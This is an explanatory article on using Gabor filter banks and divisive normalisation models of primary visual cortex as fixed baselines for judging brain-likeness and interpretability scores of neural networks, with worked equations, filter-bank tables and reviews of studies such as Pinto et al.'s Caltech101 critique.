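# Gabor filter banks and divisive normalisation models as baselines for scoring neural network representations

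## What brain-likeness and interpretability scores measure, and why they need a reference model

Gabor filter banks and divisive normalisation models are mathematical descriptions of how cells respond to images in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders (a sinusoidal grating under a Gaussian envelope). It responds to edges of one orientation and scale, and a bank of such filters covers many orientations, scales and positions. Divisive normalisation divides each unit's response by a constant plus the pooled responses of other units. Neuroscientists built these models to explain recordings from cats and monkeys. Researchers have since also used them as baselines, by giving a hand-specified model and an artificial neural network the same test and comparing their scores.

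A neural network for vision processes an image in a series of stages, or layers. The numbers that a model computes from an image at one stage are called a representation. Researchers have devised scores for how closely a network's representations resemble the brain's, and for how well a person can understand them. Either kind of score is hard to interpret on its own.

In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) trained a convolutional network, which sweeps small filters across an image, to predict the firing rates of 355 neurons in macaque V1. On images not used in training, the predicted and measured rates had an average correlation of 0.493, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship. Whether 0.493 is good depends on how well any model could have done with neurons this noisy, and how well a much simpler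 model would have done on the same images.

### Predicting responses, and the limit that noise sets

The recordings came from an earlier experiment on anaesthetised monkeys. The experimenters showed each of 270 natural images 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. The images were large enough to cover every neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which light can change that neuron's firing. Kindel and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing over the 20 presentations and used their models to predict the averages.

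A model that predicts brain responses from image features is an encoding model. It usually has two parts. The first turns the image into features, for instance the outputs of a filter bank or of one network layer. The second is the readout, a set of fitted weights that maps the features to the response of one neuron, or of one voxel (a small block of brain tissue in a scan). For a linear readout the prediction is

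response = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where the z's are the features of the image, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted separately for each neuron.

The readout can account for much of a model's score by itself. One of Kindel and colleagues' comparison models had 16,478 features, and they fitted its readout on 216 images, 80% of the set. With so many more weights than images, an unconstrained fit could reproduce the training responses from almost any features. They therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and scored every model on images outside the fit. Even so, a score reflects both the features and the readout. Running a second set of features through the same readout procedure is the obvious way to find out what the first set contributed.

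Noise in neural responses limits how high a model can score. A neuron fires a different number of times when the same picture appears again, and a model whose only input is the picture cannot predict that variation. To estimate the limit, Kindel and colleagues simulated responses with the same mean and variability as the real ones, averaged 20 of them for each image, and correlated these averages with the measured rates. The result is roughly the highest correlation a model could achieve. Dividing each neuron's score by its own limit raised the network's average from 0.493 to 0.556. (The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEV, makes a similar correction in terms of variance.) Counting only neurons that fired more than five times a second raised the corrected average to 0.69. The network therefore has three defensible scores on one set of recordings, and comparisons between papers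 that treat noise or select neurons differently can easily mislead.

The correction does not show how well a simple model would have done. To test this, Kindel and colleagues used the same division of images into training and test sets to fit readouts to the raw pixels, to a fixed set of Gabor-like wavelets (the 16,478 features above), and to layers of VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. Their own network did better than all of these. This result is more informative than 0.556 alone, but the comparison was uneven because they fitted every parameter of their own network to V1 responses, and only the readouts for the wavelets and VGG-16.

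### Two kinds of score

Brain-likeness scores compare a model with brain recordings or behaviour. Some use a readout to predict responses from the model. Others compare the similarity of representations without a readout. The researcher measures how differently the model responds to each pair of images, does the same for the brain area, and checks whether the two patterns of differences agree. A third kind compares tuning properties. The researcher measures which feature values, such as orientation or stripe width, each model unit responds to most strongly and how sharply it is tuned, then compares the distribution of these measurements with the distribution in real neurons.

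Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) combined several neural and behavioural benchmarks into one score for object-recognition networks in *Brain-Score*. Composite scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, but the relation weakened at about 70% accuracy. They also found considerable variability in the neural and behavioural responses that none of the networks predicted. A composite score ranks networks against each other, but the ranking does not show how much better the whole group is than a model of V1 with no training.

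Interpretability scores measure how well a person or a program can describe what a unit does or predict how it will respond to new inputs. In a typical procedure, a person sees several images that activate a unit strongly, then predicts which of two new images will activate it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers and uses no brain data.

A model can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. In *GaborNet Visual Encoding*, Cui, Qiao and colleagues (2021) described this problem in encoding models for human brain scans. Hand-designed features were easy to interpret but limited in their predictions, while features from deep networks predicted better but were harder to interpret. They combined the two approaches in a network whose first layer consists of Gabor filters with adjustable parameters. The two kinds of score also need different reference points. For a brain-likeness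 score, repeated presentations can be used to estimate the ceiling, but a floor is still needed. For an interpretability score, chance provides the floor (50% in the procedure above), but it is harder to know what score the same raters would give a unit with a perfectly simple function.

### Where the standard model of V1 came from

The hand-specified model began with recordings from single cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a paper on receptive fields in the cat's visual cortex in 1959, and the work led to a Nobel Prize in 1981 (Robertson, 2009, *A celebration of the 50th anniversary*). Their longer study, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), sorted 303 cortical cells into two groups.

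They called 233 of the cells simple. A simple cell's receptive field is divided by straight, parallel boundaries into regions where light excites the cell and regions where light inhibits it. The experimenters could usually use a map of these regions to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a new shape. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that filled the central region, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

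The other 70 cells were complex. They too preferred edges or bars of a particular orientation, but a map made with small spots of light did not predict their responses. One responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel warned that their list of types was unlikely to come close to describing the whole area. Kindel and colleagues make a similar point about the classical models, which often fail on natural images.

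A simple cell's alternating regions look much like the bright and dark stripes of a Gabor filter. Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded that the Gabor function is a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields. Theorists modelled complex cells with a quadrature pair, two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter cycle in phase. Like a complex cell's response, the sum of the filters' squared responses, known as energy, changes little when a pattern shifts slightly.

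Filter and energy models left some of the physiology of V1, also called striate cortex, unexplained. In *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, Heeger (1992) added mutual inhibition among the cells, so that each cell's response depends on the activity of others and adjusts to the contrast of the image. The modified model accounted for a significantly larger body of measurements. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997) studied the same problem in monkeys in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*. A purely linear model of these cells doesn't capture, among other things, the drop in their gain at high contrast.

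*Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) extended the Gabor model from single cells to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood-oxygen changes in voxels that each contain many cells. Two of the researchers viewed 1,750 natural photographs in a scanner. The team fitted a readout from a pyramid of Gabor wavelets to each voxel in V1 and the neighbouring areas V2 and V3. They then recorded responses to 120 new photographs, predicted the pattern of voxel activity for each one, and picked the photograph whose prediction best matched the measured pattern. The method chose correctly for 92% of the images in one person and 72% in the other, against 0.8% by chance. Those figures use responses averaged over 13 presentations. With single presentations they fell to 51% and 32%, so a score like this depends heavily on how often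 the experimenter repeats the images.

Kay and colleagues also compared their Gabor model with a reduced baseline model that kept the location and size of each voxel's receptive field but discarded its orientation and stripe width. They did this because neighbouring points in the visual field project to neighbouring points in early visual cortex, so a model might identify images merely from where in the picture there was something to see. By extrapolation, the reduced model's accuracy would fall to 10% with about 126,000 candidate images, and the Gabor model's would fall to that level with about three billion.

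### Three jobs for a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline is a reference model in which the researcher sets the features without training them on images, labels or brain data, and fits only the readout. The Gabor models described above are fixed baselines, and they can serve as a floor, a rival hypothesis or a test case.

Used as a floor, the baseline gives the score that a network should exceed before anyone credits its training or depth. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, which searched through many candidate vision models, uses a V1-like model as this floor. The V1-like model's score measures the "trivial regularity" in a set of test images, and a promising model has to score higher. The margin is the network's score minus the baseline's, both obtained by the same procedure.

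As a rival hypothesis, the baseline is the claim that cells in a given brain area compute oriented, normalised filter responses. This is a serious theory of V1, so if a network only ties with the baseline there, the result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated account. It is a poor theory of the ventral visual cortex, the areas beyond the early ones that respond to objects, faces and scenes. Cui and colleagues cite a voxel-by-voxel comparison in which the Gabor model predicted primary visual cortex more accurately and a model built from scene categories did better in later areas. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* similarly uses a structural model for early visual areas and a semantic one for areas further forward. There are alternatives to the Gabor account even in early cortex. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain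 Activity*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) hypothesised that early visual representations are adapted to the statistics of natural images, and used an algorithm to learn the features from unlabelled pictures.

The baseline can test the scoring method because the researcher wrote the filters and knows in advance what each one detects. If a program that describes network units reports that a Gabor filter for narrow vertical stripes detects zebras, the error comes from the program or the images it was given. If human raters can't predict that filter's responses either, a low score for a network unit is weak evidence that the unit is hard to interpret.

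A baseline can serve as a rival hypothesis or as a floor, and these uses call for different models. A rival hypothesis should be the strongest version the researcher can build, with normalisation and carefully chosen filters, while a floor can be deliberately crude. Beating a crude floor therefore isn't enough to refute the theory of V1.

### A V1-like model against an object-recognition benchmark

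*Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) describes the best-known case of a V1 model exposing a weak test. The test was Caltech101, then a standard object recognition benchmark, which holds 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories plus one of backgrounds. Guessing gives less than 1% correct, and several published systems had passed 60%, which looked like progress towards recognising objects as people do.

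Pinto and colleagues built what they called a neuroscientist's "null" model. It shrinks the image to greyscale, normalises each pixel by its immediate neighbourhood, and applies 96 Gabor filters (16 orientations at six spatial frequencies). It then clips the responses to between 0 and 1 and normalises again, across all filters within a window of three by three pixels. All the filters have the same phase, so the model imitates only simple cells and has no quadrature pairs to absorb small shifts. It has no mechanism designed to handle changes in an object's position, size or pose. They trained a standard linear classifier on a compressed version of the output to choose the category.

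The model scored 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. That was as good as or better than the five published systems in the comparison, some of which had their own V1-like stages and additional mechanisms for tolerating variation. A hybrid of several existing methods had scored higher. The same kind of classifier on raw pixels scored only 16% and 17%, so the filters contributed a great deal. Control runs with noise images and with scrambled category labels both gave chance performance, as they should.

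Either V1 was better at recognising objects than anyone had supposed, or the benchmark was not testing object recognition. To find out which, Pinto and colleagues made a test that looks far easier. It had two categories, cars and planes, rendered from a handful of three-dimensional models so that they could vary position, scale and pose by known amounts. As the variation grew, the V1-like model's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance with two categories. Increasing the training set from 100 to 1,530 images per category raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at one of the levels of variation, so a lack of training data was not the reason for the fall.

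They concluded that the model had done well on Caltech101 because the benchmark was inadequate. Its backgrounds vary with the category, and in most of its pictures the photographer has already framed the object, so a model can score well without tolerating much variation. Caltech256, a larger successor, had a similar weakness. The V1-like model reached 24% on its 257 categories, which was competitive with early published results.

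The argument uses the baseline both as a floor for other systems' scores and as a check on the test itself. Because the baseline scored 61%, a score of 60% deserved much less credit than it had seemed to. Pinto and colleagues also knew that their V1-like model had no mechanism for tolerating variation, so its high score was evidence against the test. The model failed in the cars-and-planes experiment, but they did not report how the five published systems would have done on it, so those systems may or may not have failed too.

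## Building a Gabor filter bank

Pinto and colleagues used single-phase filters in their V1-like model and resized every Caltech101 photograph so that its longest edge was 150 pixels. These shortcuts do little harm in classifying photographs, but a model that predicts neural responses needs quadrature pairs and filter sizes specified in degrees of visual angle. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, built such a bank to predict the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They considered it a strong baseline because a model of this kind had the best result at the time in a public challenge to predict monkey V1 responses to natural images.

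### From pixels to degrees

Physiologists measure receptive fields in degrees of visual angle, the angle that something takes up at the eye. A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. A filter bank works in pixels, so the first step is to convert degrees to pixels. The monkeys in Cadena and colleagues' experiment sat 100 centimetres from a screen that was 40 centimetres and 1,600 pixels wide. At that distance, one degree covers about 1.75 centimetres, or 70 pixels.

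Any later resizing changes the number of pixels per degree. Cadena and colleagues showed images 140 pixels (2 degrees) wide, cut out the central 80 pixels and halved the resolution, which left 40 by 40 pixels at 35 pixels per degree. They then rescaled the pixel values to zero mean and a standard deviation of one. A filter 21 pixels wide spans 0.60 degrees on these smaller images, but would have spanned 0.30 degrees on the originals.

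*Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* takes more steps to convert pixels to degrees for photographs that people viewed in a scanner. The researchers enlarged each photograph from 425 to 714 pixels, as the original display had done, and added a grey border to bring it to 1,024 pixels, or 12.05 degrees. They then halved the resolution, which gives about 42 pixels per degree. The V1 model in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* uses 18 pixels per degree, a value chosen to fit published receptive field sizes. A six-pixel filter covers 0.17 degrees under Cadena and colleagues' conversion and 0.33 degrees at 18 pixels per degree, so rebuilding a bank requires the conversion as well as the filter sizes in pixels.

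### The filter and its energy

Cadena and colleagues define a Gabor filter as

g(x, y) = exp[−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²] · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ and y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y are a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the filter. The orientation θ rotates these coordinates so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them. The exponential is the Gaussian envelope, and its standard deviation σ sets the size of the filter. The envelope is circular when the aspect ratio γ is 1, and twice as long as it is wide when γ is 0.5. The spatial frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per pixel.

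The phase φ sets the position of the stripes within the envelope. With φ = 0, a bright stripe lies at the centre and the filter is symmetrical, or even. With φ = π/2, a quarter of a cycle, the centre falls on the border between a bright and a dark stripe, and the filter is odd. Together, the two filters form a quadrature pair.

To get a filter's response at one location, multiply the image by the filter pixel by pixel and add up the products. Convolution, written ⊗, repeats this at many locations and collects the results in a map. For an image I, the pair gives an even map E, an odd map O and an energy map A:

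E = I ⊗ g(φ = 0)

O = I ⊗ g(φ = π/2)

A = E² + O²

Suppose the image is a grating with the same orientation and frequency as the filters, and that its phase differs from theirs by δ. The even response is then close to c·cos δ and the odd response to c·sin δ, where c depends on the grating's contrast and the size of the filter. The energy is c²(cos² δ + sin² δ), which equals c² whatever the phase. With c set to 1:

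| Phase of the grating, δ | Even response | Odd response | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Shifting the grating by half a cycle takes the even response from its maximum to its minimum but barely changes the energy. Real filters have a finite width, so their energy isn't perfectly constant, but for most of them it varies by no more than a few per cent. A readout that puts its weight on E or O therefore behaves like a simple cell, one that puts its weight on A behaves like a complex cell, and one that mixes them falls in between.

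Published banks differ at this stage in how they scale energy and handle negative responses. Energy rises with the square of contrast, so doubling the contrast of the grating quadruples A. According to Cui and colleagues, the Gabor wavelet pyramid that Kay and colleagues used to identify photographs from brain scans takes the square root of the energy, so its features only double. Even and odd responses can also be negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't. Cadena and colleagues pass the signed values to the readout and apply a nonlinearity after the weighted sum. *I Look in Your Eyes, Honey*, which models V1's response to faces, separates the positive and negative parts of each response and treats them as four kinds of simple cell.

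That model also makes each filter's weights sum to zero. Without this, an even filter with few stripes has more positive weight than negative, so it responds to a uniformly bright patch.

### The bank of Cadena and colleagues

The final bank has three filter sizes, with three frequencies and eight orientations at each size, which makes 24 quadrature pairs per size. All the filters have circular envelopes. Each filter is 4σ wide, and the three frequencies fit one, two or three cycles into that width.

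Responses at neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so Cadena and colleagues used a stride of six pixels (0.17 degrees). A filter s pixels wide then fits into 1 + (40 − s)/6 positions, rounded down, along each side of the 40-pixel image. The smallest filters, which are 6 pixels wide, fit into six positions per side (1 + 34/6 = 6.67), or 36 over the whole image.

| Filter size | Frequencies, in cycles per degree | Positions | Features |
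|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels (0.17°) | 5.8, 11.7, 17.5 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 2,592 |
| 11 pixels (0.31°) | 3.2, 6.4, 9.5 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 1,800 |
| 21 pixels (0.60°) | 1.7, 3.3, 5.0 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1,152 |

Each pair contributes an even, an odd and an energy map. This gives 3 × 24 × (36 + 25 + 16) = 5,544 features, concatenated into one vector per image. Each neuron's readout therefore has 5,545 parameters to fit, including the constant. The experiment used 7,250 images (1,450 photographs and four synthetic textures made from each), and Cadena and colleagues had about 4,640 left for fitting after setting some aside for validation and testing. Because they had fewer images than parameters, they relied on a penalty like the one in Kindel and colleagues' LASSO fits.

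The filter bank also has some weak spots. The smallest filters are six pixels wide and six pixels apart, so they lie edge to edge. Halfway between two neighbours, the envelope falls to about 14% of its peak, so a tiny edge there hardly affects their responses. The larger filters overlap and cover that point, though less precisely. The finest filters have three cycles in six pixels, or one pixel for each bright or dark stripe, which is the limit of what a pixel grid can represent. At that limit, vertical or horizontal stripes can't shift by a quarter of a cycle, because there is no pixel between a bright stripe and a dark one. The energy therefore doesn't stay constant as it does in the table above.

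### A grid, a search or measured cells

The oldest way to set the parameters is to lay them out on a regular grid. The Gabor wavelet pyramid does this by doubling the frequency at each level and packing the filters more closely as they shrink. *Neural Associations of the Early Retinotopic Cortex with the Lateral Occipital Complex* describes a version with six levels, which have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cycles across a field of 20 degrees. Gaziv's (2016) published code for generating such filters, *Gabor Wavelet Pyramid*, places those with f cycles on an f by f grid. Applied to the six levels, that rule would give 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 positions, or 10,920 energy features with eight orientations.

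A grid needs no brain data and is easy to describe, but researchers still have to choose its range. The pyramid's frequencies run from 0.05 to 1.6 cycles per degree, and those of Cadena and colleagues start at 1.7, so the two banks share no frequencies even though both use standard Gabor filters. The pyramid had to cover a wide field for scanner voxels, while the bank of Cadena and colleagues had to cover a patch of about one degree near the centre of gaze. Both ranges are therefore defensible, but neither bank would be a fair baseline on the other's data.

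Cadena and colleagues chose their settings by trying a number of combinations, fitting the readout for each, and keeping the combination that best predicted responses to the validation images. This stretches the definition of a fixed baseline, because neural responses influenced the features. The influence is small, though, because the search chose only a few settings shared by all 166 neurons, while the convolutional network they trained on the same recordings has roughly 24,000 shared parameters. Cui and colleagues' GaborNet clearly falls outside the definition, because it adjusts the frequency, orientation, size and phase of its filters during training on brain responses.

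The settings a search finds to predict best with the available data may not be the ones that describe the cells. Cadena and colleagues tried adding filters with several aspect ratios between 0.5 and 1, but performance did not improve. They suggested that the extra features harmed generalisation. Under their sizing rule, adding a second set of filters with a ratio of 0.5 would have raised the count from 5,544 to about 8,600. The result is not evidence that receptive fields in V1 are round. *I Look in Your Eyes, Honey* uses elongated filters, with an aspect ratio of 1.5 taken from recordings of simple cells.

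The third method starts from such recordings. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of an object-recognition network with a model of V1 called the VOneBlock. It draws its filter parameters at random from published distributions of preferred orientation, preferred frequency, and receptive field size and shape in V1. The filters vary much more than those in the first layer of an ordinary network.

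The standard VOneBlock has 512 channels, each with its own filter parameters. It sets negative responses to zero in the 256 simple-cell channels and computes the energy of a quadrature pair in the 256 complex-cell channels. Each channel is a map of 56 by 56 positions, and since Dapello and colleagues take the image to span 8 degrees, neighbouring positions are 0.14 degrees apart. Every filter takes input from only one of the image's three colour channels.

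The last stage rescales the responses to match the average spike counts of macaque V1 neurons in a 25-millisecond window (0.324 spikes with a stimulus and 0.073 without), then adds random noise with variance equal to the response. This imitates the variability of real neurons, whose spike-count variance roughly equals their mean spike count. Dapello and colleagues leave the noise on during training and use, but a researcher can switch off any component, and a baseline for averaged responses doesn't need the noise.

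Dapello and colleagues tested their filters and those of Cadena and colleagues on the same 102 macaque V1 neurons. Their own sampled parameters explained 0.375 of the variance, and Cadena and colleagues' searched parameters explained 0.296. Dapello and colleagues attribute the improvement to the physiological data. But Cadena and colleagues had tuned their parameters for different neurons, images about 1 degree across and a different kind of readout, while this test used 4-degree images. The comparison is good evidence that a searched bank can perform much worse on new data, but weaker evidence that sampled parameters would outperform searched ones on the data used for the search.

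Sampling from measured cells also requires choosing which cells to use. *Uncomfortable images produce non-sparse responses in a model of primary visual cortex* sets up one V1 model in two ways: with a small grid of two frequencies, four orientations and two phases, and with distributions from single-cell recordings. The frequency and phase recordings come from macaques, and the orientation recordings come from cats. The frequency data describe cells at the very centre of gaze, while the orientation data cover the central 15 degrees. Position matters because a convolutional bank has the same filters everywhere, whereas receptive fields in many visual areas grow almost in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze (Rezai, Boyraz Jentsch and Tripp, 2016, *A Rich Source of Labels for Deep Network Models*).

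### What "fixed" leaves open, and how a bank fails

Even when the filters stay fixed during fitting, the experimenter has to choose the scale, the frequencies, the spacing, the treatment of colour and the form of the energy. A poor choice in any of these lowers the baseline's score and makes a network look better by comparison.

Scale is the easiest parameter to get wrong. Cadena and colleagues tested its effect on VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, by enlarging and shrinking the input. The layer that best predicted V1 shifted towards the one whose receptive fields then matched V1's in size. A Gabor bank has no deeper layers to compensate for a wrong scale. If its largest filter is half the size of a neuron's receptive field, the readout has to build the response from several smaller filters. No weighting will recover fine detail if the smallest filter is too large. Some parameters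 also warrant more values than others. Kay and colleagues restricted the tuning of their pyramid and found that orientation and spatial frequency both helped to identify images, but frequency helped more.

A filter bank can also miss differences in colour. *Natural scene sampling* averages the three colour channels to get each pixel value, so a border between a red and a green area with the same average disappears. This does not matter when the subjects saw grey images, as Cadena and colleagues' monkeys did. The VOneBlock preserves colour, but none of its filters compares one colour channel with another.

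A Gabor baseline computed from still frames also leaves out motion, which can matter when the stimuli are videos. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* (Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences, 2026) discusses an earlier study that used such a baseline for videos of computer-rendered scenes. In that study, a model of the scenes' three-dimensional surfaces predicted activity in scene-responsive brain areas better than the Gabor features did. Nearby surfaces move differently from distant ones in a video, so the surface model may have been predicting responses to motion, which the Gabor features did not capture. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues instead used still photographs, mostly of interiors, and found that the Gabor features predicted better. Because they changed the type of scene as well as removing motion, the missing motion is a plausible but unestablished explanation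 for the reversal. They recommend including every relevant type of low-level feature in the baseline, especially those that vary along with the features under test.

Coarse spatial sampling discards information about where things are. GIST, a widely used summary of a scene, averages the output of oriented filters over a few large regions of the image. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues report that, in the video study, the Gabor baseline did more than twice as well as a GIST baseline in the same scene areas. The two baselines differ in other respects, but using GIST alone would have given a much lower baseline score.

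The opposite mistake is to use so many filters that the readout can't be estimated. Kindel and colleagues' wavelet model is an extreme case, with far more features than training images. One remedy is a smaller bank, such as the 1,248 filters in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*. Another is to keep a large bank and restrict the readout. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* starts from 6,720 filters, picks the one that best predicts each neuron, and fits one weight for that filter's simple response and one for its complex response. The Gabor model in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* gives all positions and orientations equal weight and fits one weight for each of five frequency bands. Such restrictions prevent overfitting, but they also prevent the model from describing neurons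 that combine several filters. Cadena and colleagues' model can describe such neurons because it has 5,544 separate weights.

Feature scale affects the fit when the regression penalises large weights. A 21-pixel filter covers about 12 times the area of a 6-pixel one, so if both have the same peak height, its response to a matching grating is about 12 times as large and its energy about 150 times as large. The penalty then favours the larger filter, which needs only small weights to have an effect. Cadena and colleagues standardised VGG-19's features because features with different variances would in effect have faced different penalties. The same step makes sense for a Gabor bank, particularly one that mixes even and odd responses with energies.

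## Adding divisive normalisation

The energy of a quadrature pair keeps rising with contrast, whereas a V1 neuron's firing rate levels off. Overlaying a grating with a second one at right angles barely changes the energy of a filter tuned to the first, but it weakens the response of many V1 neurons. Divisive normalisation, a step added after the filters, reproduces both effects.

### The equation and a worked example

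The normalised response R of unit j is

Rⱼ = γDⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ pₖⱼDₖⁿ)

where Dⱼ is the unit's drive, its response before normalisation. Drives can't be negative. For a simple cell, D is the filter's output with negative values set to zero, and for a complex cell it can be the square root of the energy. The sum runs over the normalisation pool, the units whose responses enter the divisor, and the pool weight pₖⱼ sets how much unit k contributes to it. The factor γ sets the maximum response. A baseline can leave γ out, because the fitted readout rescales every feature anyway.

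The exponent n controls how steeply the response rises at low contrast. A larger exponent also gives the strongest drives a larger share of the pool. Measured exponents in V1 mostly lie between 1 and 3.5 and average about 2. With n = 2, the numerator for a complex cell is its energy.

The semi-saturation constant σ has the same units as the drive. When the pool's sum is far below σⁿ, the divisor is nearly constant and the response grows as it would in a plain filter bank. When the sum is far above σⁿ, the response depends on the unit's drive relative to the pool and hardly changes with overall contrast. The constant also prevents division by zero when the image is blank.

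In this example, n is 2, σ is 0.2, and a unit's drive equals the contrast c of a grating at its preferred orientation. The pool covers all orientations, and its weighted sum for any single grating is the square of that grating's contrast. A mask of contrast m at right angles to the preferred orientation adds m² to the pool and nothing to the unit's drive. The unit's response, as a fraction of its maximum, is c² / (0.04 + c² + m²).

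| Contrast of the grating | Energy | Normalised response | Normalised response with a 0.4-contrast mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

As contrast rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the energy increases 64-fold but the normalised response increases less than fivefold. At a contrast of 0.2, which equals σ, the response is half its maximum. Adding the mask raises the divisor from 0.08 to 0.24, which reduces this response from 0.50 to 0.17. The mask has the same effect as a larger semi-saturation constant, raising the grating contrast that produces a half-maximum response from 0.2 to about 0.45.

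### Why a readout can't do the same job

A flexible readout can reproduce some of the effects of normalisation. Cadena and colleagues applied a nonlinearity after the weighted sum of Gabor features, which can make the predicted response level off. But this limiting depends on the strength of the response, whereas in normalisation it depends on the contrast of the image.

In the worked example, a tilted grating that gives the unit half the drive of the preferred grating produces a quarter of the response at every contrast. If the divisor contained only the unit's own drive, this ratio would rise from 0.29 at a contrast of 0.1 to 0.85 at 0.8, and the unit would lose most of its orientation selectivity in high-contrast images. The orientation tuning of real V1 neurons changes little with contrast.

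Negative readout weights could imitate the effect of the mask. A negative weight on the orthogonal filter subtracts an amount that depends only on the mask, so it reduces strong and weak responses by the same amount and can push the prediction below zero. Division instead removes a fraction of the response that shrinks as contrast rises, from about three-quarters at a contrast of 0.1 to a fifth at 0.8.

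Normalisation also predicts that a pattern can excite a neuron when shown alone but reduce its response to another pattern. Suppose the mask is not quite orthogonal and gives the unit a fifth of the drive of a preferred grating. At a contrast of 0.4, the mask alone produces a response of 0.03. Adding it to a preferred grating of the same contrast lowers the response from 0.80 to 0.64, even though the two drives add up. If the pool extends beyond the receptive field, the model also reproduces surround suppression, in which a neuron fires less as a grating spreads past that field.

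### Orientation, scale and space

The simplest normalisation pools contain only filters at one position. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, which predicts fMRI responses, divides each filter's output by the summed output of filters at the same position with different orientations. The paper restricts the pool to one position for simplicity, since this leaves far fewer parameters to set. The V1-like model of Pinto and colleagues uses a wider pool that also includes other scales and neighbouring pixels.

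If the divisor pools over scale and all the filters have the same peak height, the largest filters produce far more energy than the smallest and dominate the divisor. No single σ would then suit every size. One remedy is to rescale the filters first, so that a matching grating at full contrast gives each of them the same drive. Standardising the features for the readout should wait until after the division, because it produces negative values, which could make the divisor zero if they entered the pool.

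There has been less evidence on how far the pool should extend across the image. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* (Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models typically normalise each pixel separately or weight the whole image equally, and that physiology supports neither. To estimate the extent from human perception, Hassan and colleagues asked seven people to detect a small Gabor patch on top of a striped mask with the same orientation and stripe width, and varied the size of the mask.

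At 5 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, larger masks made the patch harder to detect, but only up to a certain size. Hassan and colleagues fitted a normalisation model to these results and obtained a Gaussian pool with a standard deviation of 0.65 stripe cycles. That is 0.65 degrees for stripes of one cycle per degree and 0.16 degrees for four cycles per degree. The pool was about the same size at both distances.

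A filter bank can include such a pool by adding one convolution that blurs each map before the division. In Cadena and colleagues' bank, a standard deviation of 0.65 cycles is about 2 pixels for the two-cycle filters that are 6 pixels wide, and about 7 pixels for those that are 21 pixels wide. The blur has to come before the bank discards all but every sixth position, because with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a neighbour 6 pixels away has almost no weight.

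Using the estimate for those recordings is still an extrapolation, because the neurons' receptive fields lay 1 to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze, a range that Hassan and colleagues did not test. At the centre, the mask made the patch harder to detect, but the mask's size made no difference. They would make the normalisation perfectly local to match that result. They list several possible explanations for the difference between central and peripheral vision but could not settle on one.

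### Equal or tuned weights

Heeger's 1992 model gives all orientations equal weight in the pool. Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, describe images for which equal weights fail. They compared fMRI responses to patterns of straight, parallel lines (gratings) and patterns of curved lines (snakes). The two had roughly the same contrast energy, but the snakes evoked about twice the response in V1, V2 and V3.

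A plain energy model predicted similar responses to both. In one of the four data sets, its predictions for V3 were worse than guessing the average response every time. Adding a pool with equal weights over orientations, stripe widths and nearby positions barely improved the predictions, because this pool gives the same total whether the energy lies in one orientation or many.

Fang and colleagues then changed only the pool weights. At a unit's own position, the pool still included every orientation equally, but from neighbouring positions it included only the unit's preferred orientation. The divisor is therefore larger for gratings, where neighbouring parts share an orientation, than for patterns of curves, where they often differ. The revised model predicted the twofold difference, and on the full sets of 39 to 50 patterns it explained 55% to 77% of the variance in each area's responses.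 It has three fitted parameters, the same number as the equal-weights model, so the improvement did not come from extra parameters.

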